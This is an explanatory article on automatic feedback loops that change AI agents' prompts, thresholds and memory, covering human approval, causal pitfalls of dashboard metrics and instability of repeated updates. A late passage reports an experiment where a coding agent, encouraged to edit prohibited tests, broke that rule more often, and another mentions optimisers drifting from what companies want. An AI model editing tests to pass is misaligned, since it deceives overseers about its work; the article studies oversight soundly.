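# When analytics dashboards change an AI agent's policy: feedback loops and human change control

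## How a dashboard comes to set an agent's policy

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, usually over several steps. It might look up an order, issue a refund, edit a file or pass a conversation to a member of staff. Companies that run agents record what the agents do, summarise the records as metrics on a dashboard, and use the metrics to decide what to change. A person has usually made that decision, but by 2026 several large vendors offered software that drafts the change, and some of it can also apply it. In an automatic policy loop, metrics change how an agent behaves without a person deciding on the change. The appeal is that the loop can respond quickly to a fault, without waiting for someone to notice. Whether it responds well depends on how well a metric can predict the effect of a change, and on what happens when changes follow one another week after week.

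An agent's policy is whatever determines how it behaves, including its prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the rules that route requests to different models, numerical thresholds, tool permissions, stored memory, and the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it). Operators can change most of these without releasing new code. *AgentCore optimization*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, describes "configuration bundles", which are versioned snapshots of an agent's prompt, model choice and tool descriptions, stored separately from its code. Switching bundles changes the agent's behaviour, and a program can make the switch as easily as a person can.

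Telemetry is the data recorded while an agent is in use, such as its steps, tool calls, costs, ratings and outcomes. Engineers call the full record of one run a trace. A dashboard metric is a number computed from many of these records, such as this week's average customer rating or the share of chats that ended with a human. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* sorts useful signals into automated quality scores, explicit user feedback, behaviour such as retries and abandoned tasks, and business results such as resolution time. AWS recommends collecting all of them because each catches failures the others miss. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents* (2026), the most dangerous agent failures raise no error and look fine on dashboards, and often come to light only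 through complaints weeks later.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company's customer-support agent either answers a chat itself or hands it to a person. For each chat, the agent produces a score from 0 to 1 for how confident it is that it can resolve the problem. If the score is below a threshold, initially 0.60, the agent hands the chat over. Afterwards, the customer can rate the conversation from 1 to 5.

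Every Monday a scheduled job takes the past week's ratings and computes two averages, one for the chats that the agent answered and one for the chats that staff answered. It then resets the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + *k* × (average staff rating − average agent rating)

The company chooses *k* once, when it sets up the job. If *k* were 0.1 and staff led by half a point, the threshold would rise by 0.05, from 0.60 to 0.65. The agent would then hand over chats scoring between 0.60 and 0.65, which it would have answered the week before. If the agent led, the threshold would fall and the agent would keep more chats.

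This small arrangement contains every step of the loop. The agent acts, and the company's systems log each chat with its confidence score, who answered it, and the customer's rating if there is one. The job reduces the log to two averages, discarding everything else about the chats, including what the customers wanted and how hard their problems were. (Staff and agent may well have received different sorts of chat, which statisticians call confounding.) A rule turns the averages into a threshold, the job writes that threshold into the live settings, and from Monday the agent divides the chats differently. The job then uses the ratings from the new division to set the threshold again.

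Here the rule is one line of arithmetic, but many newer products replace it with a second AI model that reads traces of poor performance and writes a revised prompt. This makes the loop more capable but harder to bound, because a new prompt can change how the agent handles every kind of request at once, rather than just raise or lower a threshold.

### Four degrees of automation

The same metrics can feed arrangements that leave very different amounts to people.

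| Degree | What the software does | What a person does | In the support example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand editing | Computes and displays the metrics | Interprets them and edits the policy | A manager looks at the ratings and resets the threshold |
| Approval | Drafts a specific change as well | Accepts or rejects each draft | The job suggests 0.65 and a manager confirms it |
| Automatic within limits | Applies changes that someone has classed as low-risk, and queues the rest | Draws the limits and decides on the queue | The job may move the threshold by 0.02 a week; a bigger move waits for a manager |
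| Fully automatic | Applies every change | Chooses the metric and the rule at the outset | The job resets the threshold every Monday |

The Monday job described above is fully automatic. Its designers made some decisions in advance, but nobody decides on individual changes. An arrangement that is automatic within limits is also an automatic policy loop while the changes stay inside those limits.

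AWS's *Introducing the agent performance loop* describes how Amazon's own product revises an agent with a developer's approval. A developer points the service at an agent's traces and names an evaluator, a scoring procedure that is often itself an AI model grading the transcript. The service then drafts a new system prompt or new tool descriptions meant to raise that score. The developer can run the revised agent on a fixed set of test cases, and then in an A/B test, which splits live traffic between the old and new versions and reports whether the difference is statistically significant. If the results look good, the developer makes the new version the default. AWS called the first release "developer-triggered by design", and its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore launches capabilities for optimizing agent performance in preview* (2026) states that every recommendation needs the customer's approval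 before it ships. AWS plans to have alarms start the drafting and testing automatically whenever a score drops below a set level, with the result going into a queue for a person to review before it ships.

*Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a working deployment of the approval kind. OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings built an agent that prepares US tax returns for a network of accounting firms, and it processed 7,000 returns in one season. When an accountant's filed return differs from the agent's draft, the system records the difference. The cause may be a document the agent misread, the accountant's preference, or a figure carried over from the year before, so the team reviews and groups the differences before treating any as a fault. Recurring faults become test sets. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigates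 each fault and proposes a code change, and engineers decide what ships. At launch, a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct; within six weeks, 86% did. Engineers were developing the product throughout and there was no comparison group, so it is unknown how much of that gain came from the loop. The deployment does show that a process with human review at both ends can move quickly.

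### A fully automatic loop in code

OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents*, a tutorial written with the consultancy Bain and online since November 2025, demonstrates full automation in code. Its agent summarises sections of a pharmaceutical company's regulatory documents, and four graders score each summary from 0 to 1. The first checks that chemical names in the source appear in the summary, the second penalises lengths far from 100 words, the third measures textual similarity to the source, and the fourth, an AI model, scores overall faithfulness. A summary passes if at least three graders' scores reach their own pass marks, or if the average score reaches 0.85.

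When a summary fails, the code sends the current prompt, the summary and the graders' feedback to a second model, which writes a new prompt that takes effect immediately. The agent gets three attempts at each section. If all three fail, the code keeps the latest prompt anyway and moves to the next section. Another code sketch checks for new data every 24 hours and restarts the procedure when it finds some.

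In the sample run, which uses a stored dataset in place of live requests, the prompt went from version 0 to version 5 over five sections. On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed. Two rewrites later, version 2 averaged 0.762 and passed, because enough individual graders' scores met their thresholds. Each figure rests on a single summary, so the difference may be noise, but the pass rule did allow the loop to replace a prompt with one that had a lower average. By the end, the summarising agent's prompt included an instruction not to "paraphrase, summarize, interpret" anything in the source.

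OpenAI's tutorial acknowledges that optimisation does not always succeed, which makes it important to be able to restore an earlier prompt, and that this version of the loop risked overfitting to the graders' immediate feedback. The code is fully automatic, but the tutorial calls the example simplified and advises adding guardrails and having a person approve new prompts in real use.

The published code also depends on Evals, an OpenAI service that ran the graders. OpenAI (2026) said in June that it was winding the service down and scheduled its closure for November 30, 2026. The design doesn't depend on Evals. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a newer tutorial from May 2026, builds a related loop with the open-source testing tool Promptfoo. This newer loop can revise the agent's whole "harness", OpenAI's word for the instructions, tools, routing, output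 requirements and checks around a model, which is close to what policy means for an agent whose weights stay fixed. The tutorial leaves the degree of automation to the developer. It suggests that a common way to start is for a developer to approve each proposed change. As the team comes to trust its tests, the same system can later merge and deploy changes automatically.

Anthropic offers a similar choice for memory. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts recurring mistakes and preferences, and reorganises the agent's memory. The customer can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first. Dreaming uses session records directly rather than dashboard numbers, so it closely resembles the automatic policy loop but isn't a pure case of it. But memory is part of the policy, so a company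 that requires sign-off for every prompt edit and leaves dreaming on automatic is reviewing only some of its agent's policy changes.

### What vendors advise

In one page of its guidance, AWS argues for continuous feedback loops. It says that agents that improve in step with real use outperform agents left unchanged after launch, and that quality can decline for weeks unnoticed when teams rely only on periodic manual reviews. The page offers no measurements for the first claim, though the second is plausible for any system whose users and underlying model keep changing.

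The other page, AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, warns against agents that modify themselves while running. AWS argues that feedback is noisy, so responding to it immediately can make behaviour worse, and that a bad automatic update reaches every copy of the agent in production. It recommends offline validation, which means testing the changed agent on benchmark tasks before any customer uses it, followed by gradual rollout.

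These positions are compatible because collecting feedback continuously doesn't require acting on it immediately. AWS wants a test between the metric and the live policy. Its guidance doesn't require a person at that step, and lists less manual intervention as a benefit of the method. This is a weaker requirement than the approval step in Amazon's own product, and it would permit a fully automatic loop as long as every change passed its tests and was released gradually. The support company's Monday job would fail even this standard, because it writes an untested threshold straight into the live settings for all chats.

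Langfuse, which sells software for tracing and evaluating AI applications, sets a different limit. *AI is eating the AI engineering loop* (Verheyden, 2026) accepts that agents can now run almost every step of improving another agent, including deployment, but argues that companies should not hand over the whole loop. Verheyden reasons that a company's idea of a good answer is partly unwritten and develops as staff see new cases, so automated graders capture it incompletely and gradually go out of date. An optimiser that uses those graders as its target will improve the scores while drifting away from what the company wanted. The drift will be hard to see if people look only at the traces that software has flagged, because the software flags only the problems it is set up to detect.

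Verheyden would therefore fully automate the collection of traces and leave experiments with new variants to agents by default. For monitoring, people would keep sampling traces and reading them unprompted. Their comments would shape the test sets, and they would check some of the automated grading. People would thus put much more effort into maintaining the standard of judgment than into approving individual changes. The argument rests on Langfuse's experience with its own users and on an episode in which an agent optimised one of the company's tools against an incomplete target. Verheyden does not compare supervised and unsupervised loops, and Langfuse has a commercial interest in people reading traces. Even so, the argument exposes a gap in the AWS advice, because an offline test can catch only the failures that someone thought to include.

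### How common each degree is

The best available figures come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Respondents described how they wrote prompts for 53 deployed agents. People wrote the prompts entirely by hand for 34% of these agents and drafted them with help from a language model for 45%. Only 9%, about five systems, used software that optimises prompts automatically. One of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimisation, and interviewees said they preferred methods they could control and interpret. The Decoder's *Corporate AI agents use simple workflows with human oversight*, a news report on the same study, adds that a little over 3% relied on predefined templates or fully autonomous prompt generation.

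Hand editing still seems to have been the norm in 2025, but these numbers don't correspond exactly to the four degrees. A team may use an optimiser and still approve every prompt. A team that writes its prompts by hand may also have a scheduled job that changes a threshold, which a question about prompts could miss. The sample was small and skewed towards the researchers' professional networks. The fieldwork ended before Amazon and Anthropic released the tools described above, so present use could be considerably higher.

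*State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, another vendor of agent software, gives a rough idea of how many companies have the data for such a loop. It found that 37.3% of organisations ran evaluations on their agents' live behaviour, rising to 44.8% among those with agents already in production. Companies that don't run these evaluations could still build a loop on customer ratings or costs, as the support company does. They would need only a log, a scheduled job and permission to write to the agent's settings.

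## Why a correlation on a dashboard does not predict the effect of a change

The agent handed over the chats it predicted it would get wrong, so the gap between staff and agent ratings partly reflects differences between the chats. The support company's Monday job is therefore wrong to treat the gap as a measure of what a handover does for a customer.

A dashboard displays P(Y | A), the probability of an outcome Y, such as a satisfied customer, among the chats where the agent happened to take an action A, such as handing the chat over. This supports an associational claim about whether handovers and satisfaction go together in the data. Anyone deciding on a policy change needs a causal claim about what would happen if the policy changed. That claim requires P(Y | do(A)), the probability of a satisfied customer if the company made the agent hand over every chat, whatever it would otherwise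 have chosen.

Suppose that only one other feature of a chat matters, its difficulty, *x*. Then:

P(Y | A) = sum over *x* of P(Y | A, *x*) × P(*x* | A)

P(Y | do(A)) = sum over *x* of P(Y | A, *x*) × P(*x*)

The formulas differ only in the last term. The dashboard average weights easy and hard chats by their share of the chats the agent handed over, while the result of handing over every chat depends on their share of all chats. If the agent chose which chats to hand over by tossing a coin, the weights would match and the dashboard average would correctly predict the result of handing over every chat.

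### A thousand support chats

Take a log of 1,000 chats, 800 easy and 200 hard, in which every customer reported whether they were satisfied.

| Who answered | Satisfied, easy chats | Satisfied, hard chats | Satisfied, all chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, after a handover | 72 of 80 (90%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 152 of 240 (63.3%) |
| The agent | 612 of 720 (85%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 620 of 760 (81.6%) |

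Staff did better than the agent on easy chats and much better on hard ones. The dashboard still shows them 18.3 points behind because two-thirds of their chats were hard, compared with about one in twenty of the agent's. Difficulty is a confounder, a factor that influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A rule that follows the dashboard would stop the handovers. If the agent's past choices were as good as random within each level of difficulty, it would then satisfy 85% of the 800 easy customers and 20% of the 200 hard ones, and overall satisfaction would fall from 77.2% to 72.0%. Handing over every chat would instead raise it to 82.0%. A handover therefore raises satisfaction by 10 points on average, even though the correlation on the dashboard is negative.

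Handing over everything would also more than quadruple the staff's workload, and the 82.0% would hold only if they did as well under that load. The split figures, unlike the two overall averages, show that a smaller change could also help. Staff add 30 points on a hard chat and only 5 on an easy one, so sending them all 200 hard chats and no easy ones would give 78.0%, slightly better than today, with 40 fewer handovers.

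The assumption that choices were as good as random is doubtful, because the agent's confidence score is designed to predict which chats it can resolve. Among the hard chats, it probably kept the ones it was most likely to get right. If so, 20% is too optimistic for the 160 it handed over, and ending handovers would do more damage than calculated. Assuming the agent still satisfied 85% of the easy chats, the naive rule would break even only if it could also satisfy 52.5% of the hard chats it had handed over, which is hard to believe when it satisfied only 20% of the hard chats it kept. Sensitivity analysis, which checks how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed, is often the most useful thing an analyst can do with a log whose confounders are only partly known.

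Routing between models creates the same problem. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without new experiments, describes a router that sends harder queries to a larger model, so a plain comparison of the logs can make the larger model look worse. The paper separates two questions that dashboards tend to blur: whether the data, together with stated assumptions, could reveal the effect at all (identifiability), and how precisely a finite sample reveals it (estimation). A log ten times as long would help only with estimation. In the support example, it would show the same 63.3% and 81.6% with narrower margins of error, but comparing them would still not give the effect of the change.

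Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, found a similar reversal in the system that places advertisements on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They examined how a strong advertisement at the top of a results page affects the one below it, using 2,000 pages whose top advertisement had a low predicted click rate and 2,000 where that rate was high. Users clicked the second advertisement on 6.2% of pages in the low group and 7.5% in the high group. But when they also split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, the low group had more clicks per page in both subgroups, with 5.1% against 4.8% where the second advertisement's predicted rate was low and 18.1% against 15.6% where it was high. The likely confounder was the user's intention, since people who are shopping click more advertisements in every position.

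The click counts in that example are small enough that chance alone could produce gaps of this size. Bottou and colleagues' broader warning applies whatever the counts, because splitting the data corrects only for the confounders an analyst has thought of. A confounder that nobody has recorded could reverse the conclusion again.

### Selection and reverse causation

Like confounding, selection can make a dashboard misleading. It occurs when the records that reach the dashboard differ systematically from those that don't. Suppose staff and agent each satisfy 80 customers out of 100. Staff ask every customer for a rating and get one. The agent doesn't ask, so all 20 of its dissatisfied customers leave a rating but only half of its satisfied ones do. The dashboard then shows 80% satisfaction for staff and 67% for the agent, although they did equally well. Selection also affects teams that study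 only the traces their software has flagged, because they never see how often the same behaviour occurs in runs that went well.

In reverse causation, the supposed outcome is the cause. For example, customers who are already annoyed ask for a person, so dissatisfaction leads to handovers. A policy that made handovers harder to get would improve the handover figures but leave customers as annoyed as before, or more so. Similarly, an agent in difficulty retries, so failed runs often contain more tool calls than successful ones. If a prompt-rewriting model responded to this pattern by adding an instruction to use fewer tools, the agent would stop retrying in cases where a retry would have worked.

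### Adjusting for measured confounders

The simplest remedy, shown in the table above, is to compare similar chats with each other, then weight the results by the mix of chats in the whole population. When there are many confounders, analysts do the same with regression or machine learning. Either way, they must have measured every important factor that affects both the choice and the outcome. Statisticians call this assumption ignorability, and analysts can't confirm it from the data alone.

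They also have to measure those factors before the agent makes its choice. If staff mark a chat as "hard" after seeing how it went, the label partly depends on the outcome. Adjusting for chat length would also be a mistake if handovers make chats longer, because it would remove part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

Advertising offers the best evidence on how often adjustment fails in practice, because large platforms have run experiments to check it against. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large field experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to show its advertisements. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. People who click such advertisements are often about to buy anyway, so clicks and sales rise together even when the advertisements cause few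 of the sales. Advertisements on searches for eBay's own brand had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people who search for eBay will usually get there without one. If an agent offered a premium plan to the customers it judged most likely to buy, the sales figures would overstate the offer's effect in the same way.

Richer data may not solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared the results of 663 large experiments at Facebook with estimates that good observational methods produced from the platform's logs. The data included more than 5,000 features describing each user. The study measured "lift", the percentage increase in an outcome that the advertisements caused, at early, middle and late stages on the way to a purchase. The median lifts in the experiments were 28%, 19% and 6%. The observational estimates missed the experimental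 ones by a median of 115, 107 and 62 percentage points, so the typical error at the late stage was about ten times the typical effect.

Advertising is a hard case because platforms deliberately show advertisements to people who are likely to respond. An agent's routing may depend on much less. Gordon and colleagues concluded that such methods may not work until platforms log the features specific to each advertising auction. This is encouraging for agents because a company that builds its own router can record every input the router uses. If the router's choice depends only on those inputs, the company has measured all the confounders. This no longer holds once customers can choose for themselves, by asking for a person or picking a model from a menu.

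### Estimating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses old logs to estimate how a different policy would have done. Its basic tool is the inverse-propensity estimator. For each logged chat *i*, let *x* be what the agent knew, *a* the action it took and *y* the outcome. Let *p*(*a* | *x*) be the probability with which the old policy took that action, known as the propensity, and π(*a* | *x*) the probability with which the new policy would take it. For *n* chats, the estimated value of the new policy is:

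(1/*n*) × sum over *i* of [π(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*) / *p*(*aᵢ* | *xᵢ*)] × *yᵢ*

The ratio gives more weight to actions that were rare under the old policy and would be common under the new one. In the support example, the agent handed over 10% of easy chats and 80% of hard ones. If the new policy hands over every chat, each easy handover gets a weight of 10, each hard one gets 1.25, and chats that the agent kept get a weight of zero. The 72 satisfied easy customers become 720 and the 80 satisfied hard ones become 100, which again gives 820 out of 1,000.

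The method needs overlap as well as ignorability. Overlap means that, for every kind of chat, the old policy had some chance of taking each action the new policy would take. If the agent had never handed over an easy chat, the log would have no data on how staff handle easy chats. If the chance was tiny, the method still gives an estimate, but it is unstable. A chat that the agent handed over despite only a 1% chance of doing so counts 100 times, so a few ratings can swing the result.

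The Monday job has this problem. It sends every chat scoring below 0.60 to staff and none scoring above it, so the propensity at any score is either 0 or 1. Even if the company logged the score, which determines the choice, it would still have no overlap. It could compare chats just below 0.60 with those just above, which are nearly alike, to estimate the effect of a small change in the threshold, but that estimate would not apply to chats scoring 0.90. The company needs some randomness in the choice and a record of the probabilities, which a few automatic loops include by design.

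Analysts often combine the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. The doubly robust estimator starts from the predicted outcome of an action. Where the log contains that action, it adds the prediction error, divided by the propensity. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. But it can't remove the bias from a confounder missing from both models.

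*Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) applied these tools to choosing between language models. The researchers took a benchmark of 44,241 prompts that 13 models had all answered and simulated a log by keeping one model's answer per prompt, favouring models that had answered correctly. With cost set aside, a standard router that ignored this selection scored 66.9 on the benchmark's accuracy scale. Routers with causal corrections scored between 83.3 and 85.0, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on every model's answers. The researchers also limited the most extreme weights to keep the estimates stable.

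Those are large gains, but the simulated log was easy to correct. If accuracy on a prompt runs from 0 to 1, the sampling formula made no model more than about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as another, so overlap was excellent. Real routers often favour some models much more strongly. The routers being compared also modelled outcomes differently, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The result is good evidence that correction can work when its assumptions hold, but it does not show how often they hold in production.

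### Randomised tests

A randomised test makes the dashboard comparison valid because chance decides which chats go to staff. Neither difficulty nor anything else about the customer, recorded or not, can influence that decision, so P(Y | A) equals P(Y | do(A)).

The support company could run this test by sending a random 500 of its 1,000 chats to staff. It would expect 77.0% satisfaction during the test, almost the same as the present 77.2%. The main drawback is that staff would have to answer 500 chats instead of 240. The company would expect to find that handing chats to staff raises satisfaction by 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. That would be enough to show that ending handovers would be a mistake, though separate estimates for hard chats would need a larger sample.

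Some changes are harder to test. Bottou and colleagues note that an experiment on their advertising system required fully implementing the change and usually took a couple of months. They could randomise users, but probably not users and advertisers at once, since many advertisers compete in each auction. Support chats can also affect one another. If a test group's extra handovers lengthen the queue for everyone, customers in the comparison group also wait longer, and the test understates the new policy's effect on waiting times.

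Arena, which runs a public site where people use and compare AI models, has built a continuous experiment of this kind. It randomly selects the model that runs each live agent session and compares the outcomes. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks across 128,244 sessions. Its leaderboard, launched in June 2026, initially combined five signals: users' approval or disapproval, the balance of praise and complaints, how well the agent responds to corrections, how fast it recovers from failed commands, and whether it tries to use tools that don't exist.

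Randomisation makes the sessions comparable between models, but not every subset of sessions. An agent's response to corrections can be measured only in sessions where a user corrected it, and the model affects how often users make corrections and what they correct. A strong model might be corrected only on difficult points, which would make it look less responsive. The same problem can bias a comparison of ratings in a randomised test if one version of a company's agent makes people more likely to leave a rating.

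### Combining a small experiment with a large log

Companies usually have far more logged chats than experimental ones. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, worked out what can be learned from each when users choose their own model. Someone who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate its summaries generously, so the log overstates how well the model would do for everyone. The log usually doesn't record that taste, so a simple adjustment can't correct for it.

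Jin and Syrgkanis's method uses two sources of data. Replay runs each candidate model on stored requests to show what it would have written. A small experiment that assigns models at random measures how people rate such outputs when they haven't chosen the model. If *r*(*x*, *m*) is the average rating of output *m* for request *x* in the experiment, then the value of model *a* on that request is the average of *r*(*x*, *m*) over the outputs that *a* produces in replay. They prove that, under their assumptions, these two sources are enough to determine each model's causal value, so the log can help only by making the estimate more precise.

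Logs did better in their tests than the theorem might suggest. One test used 48 news articles and summaries from 20 models, with artificial logs and experiments created from the same stored results. Across 48 settings, the best of six methods had an average rank of 2.04. It pooled both sources and used the experiment to decide how much to trust the log. Using the log alone came second at 2.83, narrowly ahead of using the experiment alone at 2.90.

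The size of the experiment mattered. Regret is the average shortfall in score from recommending a model other than the best one for an article. With 2,000 logged records and 20 experimental ones, regret was 0.0128 using the log alone and 0.0170 using the experiment alone. With 200 experimental records, the experiment alone did slightly better than the log, at 0.0121. These gaps are small and noisy. With 20 records, the experiment-only regret changed from 0.0170 to 0.0140 in the runs with a larger log, even though that method doesn't use the log.

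One possible reason the log did well is that a recommendation only requires ranking the models correctly, and biased scores can still do that. A policy based on confounded data can therefore still be good, but the company can't tell from the log alone whether its own policy is, and Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming deployment decisions with a live randomised evaluation. Their theorem also covers only single responses. The proof doesn't apply to a conversation over several turns, because what the user says next depends on the earlier answers and on tastes the log doesn't contain.

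### Randomising inside an agent's run

Agents raise a further difficulty because each action can change the situations in which they take later ones. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, designed experiments for this setting. They randomised individual decisions within each run, whereas most trials assign a whole run to one version. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call, they used a virtual coin toss to choose whether to run it directly or have a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, review it first. The reviewer could approve the call, replace it or ask the customer for more information.

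They define the effect of a review at one point as the difference it makes to the expected final outcome, given everything that has happened in the run so far:

effect at history *h* = E[Y(review) − Y(no review) | history = *h*]

The effect of a single review depends on what happens later in the run, so they estimate it both with later reviews still random and with no later reviews. They also estimate the gain from a complete policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation. That gain isn't the sum of the single-review effects, because an early review changes which calls the agent proposes afterwards.

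Overlap also becomes scarce again in estimates of a complete policy. In a run with ten proposed calls, the chance that all ten coin tosses come up "no review" is 1 in 1,024. If all 2,280 runs in Sawarni and colleagues' main experiment were that long, only about two would match a policy of never reviewing. The researchers therefore add a statistical model of how review effects vary with the history, and their policy estimates are reliable only if that model is right.

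They checked this in their main experiment, which used a simulated shop whose customer-support agent ran on GPT-5 nano, a small model. From the 2,280 randomised runs, they estimated the gains from nine selective review policies, then tested each policy directly in 456 fresh episodes. Both methods showed a gain for all nine policies, and the direct result fell inside the estimate's 95% interval for eight. This is the most relevant evidence so far that data from one set of agent runs can predict the effect of a different policy, and it relied on randomised data.

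In the experiments, average effects also hid differences within groups of calls. When the same shop agent ran on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that only read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing requests for account details helped. On ToolSandbox, a set of simulated phone tasks, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised GPT-5 nano's score by an estimated 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one tool in the group, which builds timestamps, the estimate was 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). The study examined 49 overlapping groups of calls without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance. Sawarni and colleagues recommend using such results to choose candidates for a separate trial.

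Another experiment tested a harmful intervention. A coding agent received either neutral feedback or a message encouraging it to edit the tests, which the rules prohibited. The message raised detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failed attempt and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when one attempt was left. The intervals around the two figures overlap, so the difference is only a possible pattern, but a single average over the run would have hidden it. All these experiments used relatively small models on established benchmarks, so the effect sizes may not carry over to stronger agents with real customers.

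### When a correlation is enough

P(Y | A) is enough for many decisions. If the policy and the mix of customers stay the same, the support company can expect about 88 dissatisfied customers among the 240 it hands to staff in every 1,000 chats, and can schedule follow-up calls accordingly. This forecast is useful whether or not the handovers caused the dissatisfaction, but once the company changes who gets handed over, it has to collect new figures.

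If satisfaction suddenly drops among customers asking for refunds, an alert is useful whether the cause is a new prompt, a broken payment system or a change in who is writing in. Someone should look into it, and a false alarm takes an hour of their time. Changing the refund policy automatically in response, however, would require knowing which of those causes was responsible.

Correlations are also an easy way to decide what to study. Sawarni and colleagues accept that ordinary, unrandomised runs can reveal promising places to intervene, even though they can't establish what the intervention would do. The 18.3-point gap on the support dashboard is useful in this way, as long as it is labelled as an association and nobody connects it to the threshold. An analyst who asked why staff scored so badly would soon find that they were getting most of the hard chats, and could then test whether to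 send them the remaining hard chats too.

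## How repeated automatic updates become unstable

The support company can use a randomised test to estimate what one change to the threshold would do. But the Monday job changes the threshold every week, and each change affects the ratings behind the next one. A correction that is sensible once can overshoot when the job repeats it, and the job will sometimes correct a policy that had nothing wrong with it. Most of the theory comes from factory control, population biology and machine learning, and it applies to any rule that keeps adjusting a number.

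### Gain and delay

Let *e*(*t*) be the error in week *t*, the distance between a metric and the value at which the rule stops making changes. For the Monday job, the error is the gap between the average staff and agent ratings, and the rule stops when the gap is zero. The gain, *g*, is the share of the error that one update removes. It depends on the company's constant *k* and on how strongly the threshold affects the ratings. In the earlier example, staff led by 0.5 points and the job raised the threshold by 0.05. If that narrows the gap by 0.1 points, the gain is 0.2.

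If the job always works from up-to-date ratings, then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − *g* × e(t)

With a gain of 0.2, each weekly update leaves four-fifths of the error, and with a gain of 1, a single update removes it all. Between 1 and 2, every update overshoots, so the error changes sign each week but still shrinks. Above 2, each update overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct, so the swings grow.

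Feedback often arrives late. Customers may take a week to leave a rating, and the corrections to OpenAI's tax agent came only when an accountant filed the return. If each update responds to the error from *d* weeks earlier, then:

e(t+1) = e(t) − *g* × e(t−*d*)

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, gives the exact condition for this error to die away, crediting it to Levin and May, who published in a population biology journal in 1976, and to later work by Kuruklis:

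0 < *g* < 2 × cos(*d*π / (2*d* + 1))

| Delay in weeks | The gain must be below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 3 | 0.445 |

Suppose a satisfaction rate has been 10 points off target for two weeks and the delay is one week. With a gain of 0.5, the weekly errors are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0, and soon become negligible. With a gain of 1.2, they are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1. When the error reaches −2, the rate is almost on target, but the job is still correcting for the previous week's error of 10, so it subtracts another 12 points. Without the delay, the same gain would have produced errors of 10, −2 and 0.4.

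The limit for a one-week delay can be derived by trying a solution of the form e(t) = *r*^t, which gives *r*² − *r* + *g* = 0, an equation whose two roots multiply to *g*. When *g* is above 0.25, the roots are a complex pair of equal size, so the error oscillates and its swings change by a factor of √*g* each week. At a gain of 1.2, the swings grow by about 10% a week. At a gain of exactly 1, they stay the same size. To avoid oscillation entirely, a company has to keep the gain at or below 0.25, far below the limit in the table.

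Averaging the metric over several weeks makes it steadier but adds delay. If the job responds to a four-week average, the limit on the gain falls from 2 to about 1.17.

Running several loops at once can lower the limit further. Suppose one job lengthens the agent's answers when too few problems are resolved, and another moves chats to a faster model when replies are slow. Longer answers slow replies, and faster replies help resolution because fewer customers give up. Matsunaga extends the condition to two errors linked in this way. If each job affects the other's metric as strongly as its own, the limit on each job's own gain falls from 2 to 1 with no delay, and from 1 to about 0.37 with a delay of one week. Two teams could each find their own job safe in testing and still get growing swings when both jobs run.

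The company also needs to know how strongly its setting affects the metric. Wang and He (2008), in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*, analysed controllers that chip factories use to adjust a machine between production runs. The most common kind chooses each adjustment using an assumed figure for the adjustment's effect, and settles only if

0 < (true effect / assumed effect) × weight < 2

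where the weight is the share of the newest result that the controller takes into account. In their simulation, the true effect was 0.049 and the assumed effect 0.011. A weight of 0.6 sounds cautious, but it made the real gain about 2.7, and the output of this controller ran away. A weight of 0.15 would have given about 0.67.

If the true effect has the opposite sign to the assumed one, the gain is negative, which puts it below the lower limit, and every correction enlarges the error. A rule tuned to the support dashboard's confounded correlation would make this mistake and move the threshold in the wrong direction every week. Wang and He also show that if the effect of an adjustment keeps growing, this kind of controller eventually becomes unstable whatever its weight, even if its gain was safe at launch.

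These formulas apply when the policy is a number. When a model rewrites prompts, there is no obvious way to correct half the error, so the operator can't simply reduce the gain. The operator can still watch for a sign of instability: a metric that swings from one side of its target to the other after successive rewrites.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose 80% of customers are satisfied every week, and the company measures this on a sample of 400 chats. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measurement, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points. Weekly readings of 77% and 83% are therefore not unusual. A rule that treats 77% as a shortfall will change the policy even though satisfaction has not fallen.

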